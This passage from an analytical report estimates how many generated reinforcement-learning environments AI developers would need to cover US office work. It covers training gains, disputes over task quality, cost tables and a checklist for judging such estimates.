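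### What training on them gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models on 526 of their environments because they lacked the computing power to use all 1,000. Song and colleagues first had their Qwen models imitate a larger model's solutions in 140 environments, then used RL in the other 51. The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Collection | Outside test | Before | After |
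|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent World Model* | Issuing commands to software | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| *Agent World Model* | Customer service | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| *Agent World Model* | Real online services, such as maps and financial data | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| *EnvScaler* | Issuing commands over a long exchange | 28.9 | 41.9 |
| *EnvScaler* | Customer service | 38.2 | 44.8 |
| *EnvScaler* | Multi-step work with tools | 60.0 | 72.5 |

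Imitation accounts for much of the gain in the *EnvScaler* rows. With RL alone, the three scores rose by about 9, 4 and 3 points. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained less than 3 points on each test from RL alone, which Song and colleagues attribute to its weaker ability to explore.

Two groups have compared the collections directly and reached different rankings. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter *EnvScaler* model did better than theirs at customer service but scored 17 points below the untrained model at issuing commands. Xu and colleagues, whose comparison appeared earlier, found that *EnvScaler* helped and *Agent World Model* did not. In both comparisons, the researchers' own collection had the best average. Generated environments clearly can improve small models, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of any one gain.

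Checking the environments also improves training. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, agents learned poorly in unchecked environments because many attempts failed through no fault of the agent. They learned better once the builders verified the environments.

### What models write well and badly

Programs, databases and sample records are the easy parts of an environment for a language model to generate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5 as the generator for *Agent World Model*, the success rate at each stage rose to 99% or 100%, though most environments still had bugs. Training with software that actually runs also works better than having a model improvise the software's responses. When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-5 simulating the software, the trained model ended up slightly worse at issuing commands than before. Variations are easy too, because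 once a payroll program exists, a model can change its overtime rule or add another hundred employees. For more realistic contents, *Agent-World* used an agent to collect data from the web.

Realistic difficulty is harder to generate. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a model writes tasks in a single pass, a model of similar ability can often solve them, however convoluted the wording, so their difficulty is "largely cosmetic". Tasks that no model solves may be hard or broken. Wang and colleagues' three models never solved 24% to 28% of their training tasks, and the researchers take this as evidence of real difficulty. But if 12% to 14% of the tasks were impossible, those could make up around half of the failures. Training also helped mostly with easy work, adding 27 points on the simplest tasks in the command test and one point on the hardest.

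Graders are reliable when the result is a change in a database. On the same test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 when a model alone judged its attempts, 60.0 when code alone did, and 65.9 with both. But a model can write a rubric for a reply to an angry employee only if it can identify what a good reply contains.

Models also lack much of the information about how people do a job. A generator that starts from the name of a website can produce a plausible payroll program, but it has no way to learn that a hospital's clerks leave Ward 6 until last. *Agent World Model* leaves out logins and access rights, and *EnvScaler* leaves out network delays and other faults of real systems. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), finds that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers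 have done much less to measure diversity, complexity and realism. Published survival rates therefore mostly show whether generated environments work, and seldom whether they resemble real jobs.

### The dispute over cheap tasks

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize describe a choice between quality and quantity. With a fixed budget, a builder can craft a few tasks by hand or generate many that are less varied and less informative. They compare saving money on tasks to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari, because the computation for a task costs far more than a cheap task does. In August 2025 they predicted that, within about a year, AI developers would favour quality and increasingly move away from generated tasks.

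Prices have moved roughly as expected. In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Foody gave $2,000 as an example of what a customer pays for a legal task. But developers still use language models to generate environments, and MiMo-V2.6's developers produced thousands this way.

Testing tasks before training on them also weakens the cost argument against generated tasks. At Mechanize's prices, one attempt costs $7.50, so testing a candidate task with eight attempts costs $60. If 24% of candidates pass, finding one usable task costs about $250 in trials, roughly a tenth of the $2,400 that Mechanize expects a developer to spend on computation over the task's lifetime. The trials would remove trivial or impossible tasks, but they wouldn't identify tasks that are unlike real work.

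Foody objects that a model such as Anthropic's Claude Fable cannot reliably write the rubric criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half of them wrong, which he considers too noisy for training. A model that misunderstands a rule will probably write the misunderstanding into the rubric, so its errors are unlikely to be the random kind that would only slow training.

For some work, a language model can create tasks that it would struggle to solve. For example, it can plant a payroll error among 500 employees and record the answer for the grader, even if it would struggle to find the error itself. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a language model to create fictional worlds and exact answers to questions about them, so a model's knowledge doesn't limit the tasks. Models trained in these worlds became capable search agents. Neither method helps with a slide deck or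 a legal strategy, where the hard part is deciding what counts as good.

Foody makes exceptions for mathematics, some programming, parts of cybersecurity, and strong models that write tasks for weaker ones. The gains from *Agent World Model* and *EnvScaler* fall under the last exception. GPT-5 built and graded the environments for Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and *EnvScaler* also used larger models to train smaller ones. These results are encouraging for a developer that is catching up, but they are weak evidence on whether the strongest model can improve by practising on office tasks it wrote for itself.

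*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that models would help people build mediocre environments before they could build good ones alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. Redwood roughly guessed that engineers need a few days to build a good environment of a new type. To do this alone, a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which Redwood expected in about three years. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. That makes the engineering less of an obstacle, but it doesn't provide the missing knowledge of the job.

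Both vendors have a stake in the answer, because good automatic generation would threaten their businesses. Mechanize ends its article by advertising for engineers to build sophisticated environments. Mercor sells experts' time, and Foody says it sold 2.5 million hours in a single quarter. He also announced a valuation of $20 billion with the company's latest funding. Their view is still plausible for work that depends on judgement.

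### From a raw count to an effective one

Generating environments doesn't change how many a developer needs, but it can make the supply look much larger than it is. Hugging Face's *Environments*, a catalogue of ready-made environments, has 37 entries, including chess, a calendar and a web browser. One entry is *Agent World Model*, with 1,000 environments, and another is the set of 400 problem generators by Zeng and colleagues. Counting the contents of these two entries separately raises the total from 37 to 1,435.

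Many generated environments also cover the same work. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions in the code of their 1,000 environments, but different code can serve the same purpose. A random sample of 100 scenarios includes three pet-sitting services and two marketplaces for virtual goods, but no scenario in the sample has payroll in its name. The pet-sitting services could probably host one another's tasks, so they would count as one environment under the hosting test.

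New material tends to cover work that is already well covered. In Mercor's map of benchmarks, 29 of 36 computing occupations have a task with at least five test questions, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. A generator that starts from popular websites or existing tasks is likely to have a similar bias.

An environment should therefore count only if it passes a validity check and can host a usable task statement that no other environment in the collection can:

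**effective count = G × s × (1 − d)**

Here G is the number of environments generated, s is the share that survive the check, and d is the share of survivors that duplicate work already covered. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 environments, 24% survive, and 90% of the survivors are duplicates (an invented rate). A second batch of the same size would have more duplicates, because the first already covered the most obvious work.

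| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Valid | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Duplicates among the valid ones | 90% | 95% |
| Added to the effective count | 240 | 120 |

The developer now has 20,000 environments by the raw count and 360 by the effective count. Even 360 may be too high, because a typical generated environment is a single program with a small database. The payroll office has five programs, so a builder might have to connect several generated environments to match one setting in the estimate.

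The duplicates can still supply some of the versions that the firm multiplier requires. For example, ten payroll programs with different rules give a model practice at adapting to different firms, though they don't extend coverage to new kinds of work.

A developer could reduce duplication by starting the generator from uncovered O\*NET task statements instead of popular websites. More candidates would probably fail, because models are likely to know less about unusual work. But if survival fell to 12% and duplication to 50%, the first 10,000 candidates would add 600 environments to the effective count instead of 240.

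## Working the estimate through with numbers

Nobody appears to have published a count of the environments needed to cover the economy, so an analyst has to build the number from its parts. The closest published figures measure the software people use, or the amount of training material a developer could afford. They can still help check the result.

### The nearest published figures

The best candidate is a catalogue of software. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) set out to turn any program into an environment that a model operates with a mouse and keyboard. They used a language model with web search to list the software that workers in each O\*NET occupation use. After removing duplicates and products the model had made up, they had about 16,600 applications in about 1,400 categories. About 3,400 of these could run in isolation, because they are free, have a graphical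 interface and need neither an online account nor hardware that a computer can't imitate. The researchers built environments for 200 applications, a number they chose to fit their computing budget.

To rank the programs, they estimated how much of the economy's output depends on each one. For one occupation, the calculation is

**program's value = occupation's output × share of work done on computers × category's share of that work × program's share of the category**

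Aggarwal and colleagues then added up the results across occupations. Suppose payroll clerks do 90% of their work on computers, half of that in payroll software, and one product has half the market. About $2.1 billion of the clerks' $9.2 billion wage bill would then count towards that product. (The researchers also scaled wages up to match national output, so their figure would be higher.) A language model estimated the last two shares, so the ranking depends partly on its guesses.

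The catalogue implies 1,400 environments if one environment serves a whole category of software, and 16,600 if every product needs its own. Neither count fits the definition of an environment as a setting for work, because the payroll office uses five programs and would be counted several times, while a single spreadsheet category serves thousands of duties with different records. The 3,400 figure doesn't work either, since builders already sell copies of commercial products that would fail the isolation test.

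Two other published figures are based on a budget or the size of a training run rather than a list of work. Redwood Research calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. It thought a large developer could afford this with a twentieth of its annual budget. At those prices, most of the environments would be single training tasks rather than whole offices. Barnett and colleagues proposed 10,000 years of task time, based on the size of a training run.

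### Three cases

The table applies the formula to three cases. They start from the same usable task statements and differ only in how far training carries over between kinds of work and between firms. "Measured" means somebody counted the quantity directly, "borrowed" means the figure comes from slightly different data, and "assumed" means it is a judgement.

| Step | Basis | Broad transfer | Middle | No transfer |
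|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements (N) | Measured | 18,838 | 18,838 | 18,838 |
| Left after removing 43.9% as physical | Borrowed | 10,570 | 10,570 | 10,570 |
| Left after removing work that is hard to grade | Borrowed scores, assumed cut-off | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Statements per environment (k) | Assumed | 57 | 9 | 1 |
| Environments before differences between firms | Calculated | 93 | 590 | 5,300 |
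| Firm multiplier (m) | Assumed | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Environments needed (E) | Calculated | 93 | 1,770 | 63,600 |

The only measured input is the number of statements in O\*NET release 31.0. The physical share comes from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who scored the statements in release 30.0 instead. The grading step keeps about half of what remains, based on verification scores from an earlier version of their index. A developer who expects rubrics to work for everything digital can skip that step, which roughly doubles all three results.

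In the broad case, one environment serves a whole intermediate activity for every employer. The scaling experiments are evidence against this, because scores kept rising well beyond 100 environments. In the no-transfer case, each statement needs 12 versions of its own environment, even when several statements share programs and records. With the payroll example's multiplier of 60, the total would rise to about 318,000.

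The middle case uses detailed activities as a stand-in for the clusters the hosting test would produce, because nobody has yet run that test on the whole inventory.

Dividing by nine also assumes that the filters remove whole activities and leave the others intact. Physical and office duties tend to belong to different activities, but many activities contain both. If every detailed activity had nine statements, and the usable 28% of statements were scattered at random, about 95% of the activities would still have at least one usable statement (1 − 0.72⁹). Covering those activities would take about 1,980 environments before the firm multiplier, and the middle case would rise from 1,770 to about 5,900. The broad case would rise from 93 to about 330, because almost every intermediate activity would still have a usable statement.

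The true number should lie between the two extremes. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published their task-level data, and O\*NET publishes the links between statements and activities. An analyst could match the files and replace this range with a count. The number of software categories, 1,400, falls between 590 and 1,980, which is mildly reassuring, although a category of software is a different unit from a detailed activity.

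Payroll clerks are an example of how poorly the averages describe a single occupation. For their 21 statements, the middle inputs give 21 × 0.28 ÷ 9 × 3, or about two environments. When the statements are checked by hand, at least 17 pass the simulation test and nearly all of them fit in one office, so three payroll programs would make three environments. The two answers are close only because the average pass rate and the average number of statements per environment are both much too low for payroll, and these errors offset each other.

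### From environments to training tasks

Developers often buy by the training task, so a total in tasks may be more useful to a buyer. Converting to that total requires another assumption about how many training tasks each task statement needs. At 100 each, the 10,570 digital statements need about 1.06 million training tasks. The 5,300 statements that also pass the grading step need about 530,000.

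In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Foody said certain frontier developers "might buy 50,000 tasks a month" from Mercor. At that rate, one developer would take about 21 months to buy the 1.06 million tasks, or about 11 months to buy the 530,000.

Foody was addressing potential customers and gave the figure as an example, so it needs checking. At his example price of $2,000 a task, a customer buying 50,000 a month would pay $1.2 billion a year, while his interviewer put Mercor's annual revenue rate at about $2 billion. Mercor sold 2.5 million hours of expert time in the second quarter, enough for about 83,000 tasks a month if each takes ten hours, as in one of Foody's pricing examples. By either measure, one customer could plausibly buy 50,000 tasks a month, but several could do so only if their tasks were much cheaper and quicker to write.

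The assumed 100 tasks per statement is harder to check, because builders disagree about how many tasks an environment should hold. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used O\*NET's occupational groups to help choose 110 environments and generated 32,112 tasks for them, about 292 each. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes 43,300 tasks in 4,326 generated business environments, about ten each. At these ratios, the middle case's 1,770 environments would hold about 517,000 or 17,700 tasks. The higher figure almost matches the 530,000 above, but this is partly luck, since neither group was trying to cover the economy.

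An experiment in *CUA-Gym* suggests that having too few examples per environment can limit a model's performance. The researchers trained copies of a model to imitate successful attempts. Spreading 3,000 attempts over 80 environments instead of ten improved the score modestly. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the same 80 environments, from about 38 to 75 in each, helped substantially more. Because the models learned by imitation rather than RL, the result doesn't establish a minimum number of RL tasks per environment.

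The task total also depends on whether different firms' versions of an environment can share tasks. If each of the three versions in the middle case needed its own 100 tasks per statement, the total would rise from 530,000 tasks to 1.6 million.

A rough bill for the middle case uses the prices that Barber and Denain collected and the lifetime computing cost from Erdil and colleagues.

| Item | Quantity | Unit cost | Total |
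|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated software | 1,770 environments | $20,000 to $300,000 | $35 million to $530 million |
| Training tasks | 530,000 | $1,000 | $530 million |
| Computing for those tasks | 530,000 | $2,400 | $1.27 billion |

The total is between $1.8 billion and $2.3 billion, about a tenth of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. Their interviewees said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so a developer that refuses to share could pay considerably more. In the no-transfer case, the software alone would cost between $1.3 billion and $19 billion.

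The 10,000 years of task time is about 88 million hours, or an average of 83 hours for each of the 1.06 million tasks on the digital list. A developer could therefore cover the list once and have plenty of computing budget left, unless the average task took a person about two working weeks.

### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity check changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. The ratio in the last column is the highest result divided by the lowest.

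| Input changed | Range | Environments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements per environment (k) | 57 to 1 | 280 to 15,900 | 57 |
| Firm multiplier (m) | 1 to 12 | 590 to 7,070 | 12 |
| Usable share (p) | 14% to 42% | 870 to 2,630 | 3 |
| Task statements (N) | 18,838 to 24,300 | 1,770 to 2,280 | 1.3 |

The estimate depends most on the two inputs with the least evidence. Finding every duty that O\*NET has missed could take months and change the total by less than a third, while one good experiment on transfer between office jobs could change it tenfold.

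Even an extreme choice of filter changes the estimate less than k does. The strictest filter, which Wang and colleagues used in their 2025 study, keeps only 2,131 statements. If half of those passed the grading step, the middle case would fall fivefold, to about 355 environments.

A lower coverage target would also reduce the number of environments needed. Covering 80% of pay would take about 350 of the 1,770 environments if pay followed the 1/rank illustration, or about 820 under the flatter curve with an exponent of 0.75. Both figures assume that every kind of work needs the same number of versions.

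Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because k and m probably move together. A model that can apply its payroll training to invoicing is also likely to handle an unfamiliar payroll program. The estimate is 93 if both inputs are favourable and 63,600 if both are unfavourable, a ratio of nearly 700. The usable share may also move with k and m to some extent, since a stronger model can be a better grader.

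### A checklist for other estimates

Anyone who meets a total for the whole economy can test it with six questions.

1. What is one environment? Counting tasks instead of environments would make the collection in *CUA-Gym* look 292 times larger.

2. How much material does a category need before it counts as covered? On Mercor's map of benchmarks, 208 of 923 occupations (23%) have at least one duty with five or more test questions. Only 5% of task statements meet the same standard, and Mercor estimates that 90% of US working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. All three figures describe the same 29 benchmarks, so a seller could choose whichever suited the argument.

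3. Does the estimate treat a share of tasks as a share of wages? Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, show how far apart the two can be. By a common weighting that counts supplemental duties at half, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to language models. These include writing treatment plans and keeping records, and they take up only about 16% of the therapist's time. The researchers combined O\*NET's frequency ratings with a language model's judgements of which of two tasks takes longer, then solved for durations that add up to a working day. Their time shares, which cover nearly 18,000 tasks, are better weights than importance ratings. They still rely on a model's judgement.

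4. Has the analyst removed the same work twice? The 28% usable share already excludes physical work, because only statements that passed the physical gate received a verification score. Someone who first cuts the list to 10,570 and then takes 28% of that gets about 2,960 statements instead of 5,300. The middle case would fall to about 990 environments for no good reason.

5. How many generated environments repeat the same work? One training run in *AgentMercury* used 2,313 environments from 1,438 industries, but they contained only 93 combinations of services, an average of 25 environments for each. They may not all be duplicates, since a clinic and a garage can use the same services with different records. A buyer would have to apply the hosting test to find out. *Work Agents* recommends that builders report how many generation attempts they made, how many tasks they accepted, how many usable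 recordings of attempts resulted and what the checking cost. Those figures would reveal waste, but a buyer would still need a separate count of duplicates.

6. Which country's work does it describe? O\*NET, the official pay figures and the feasibility index all cover the United States. Mechanize's founders put pay worldwide at a little over three times the US total, but multiplying the number of environments by three would be a mistake. Payroll clerks in France and Japan also compute wages and deductions, so many kinds of work are already on the list. What differs is the language, the software and the law, which mostly affect m. Work that is common abroad and rare in the United States would add to N, and O\*NET can't show how much of it there is.
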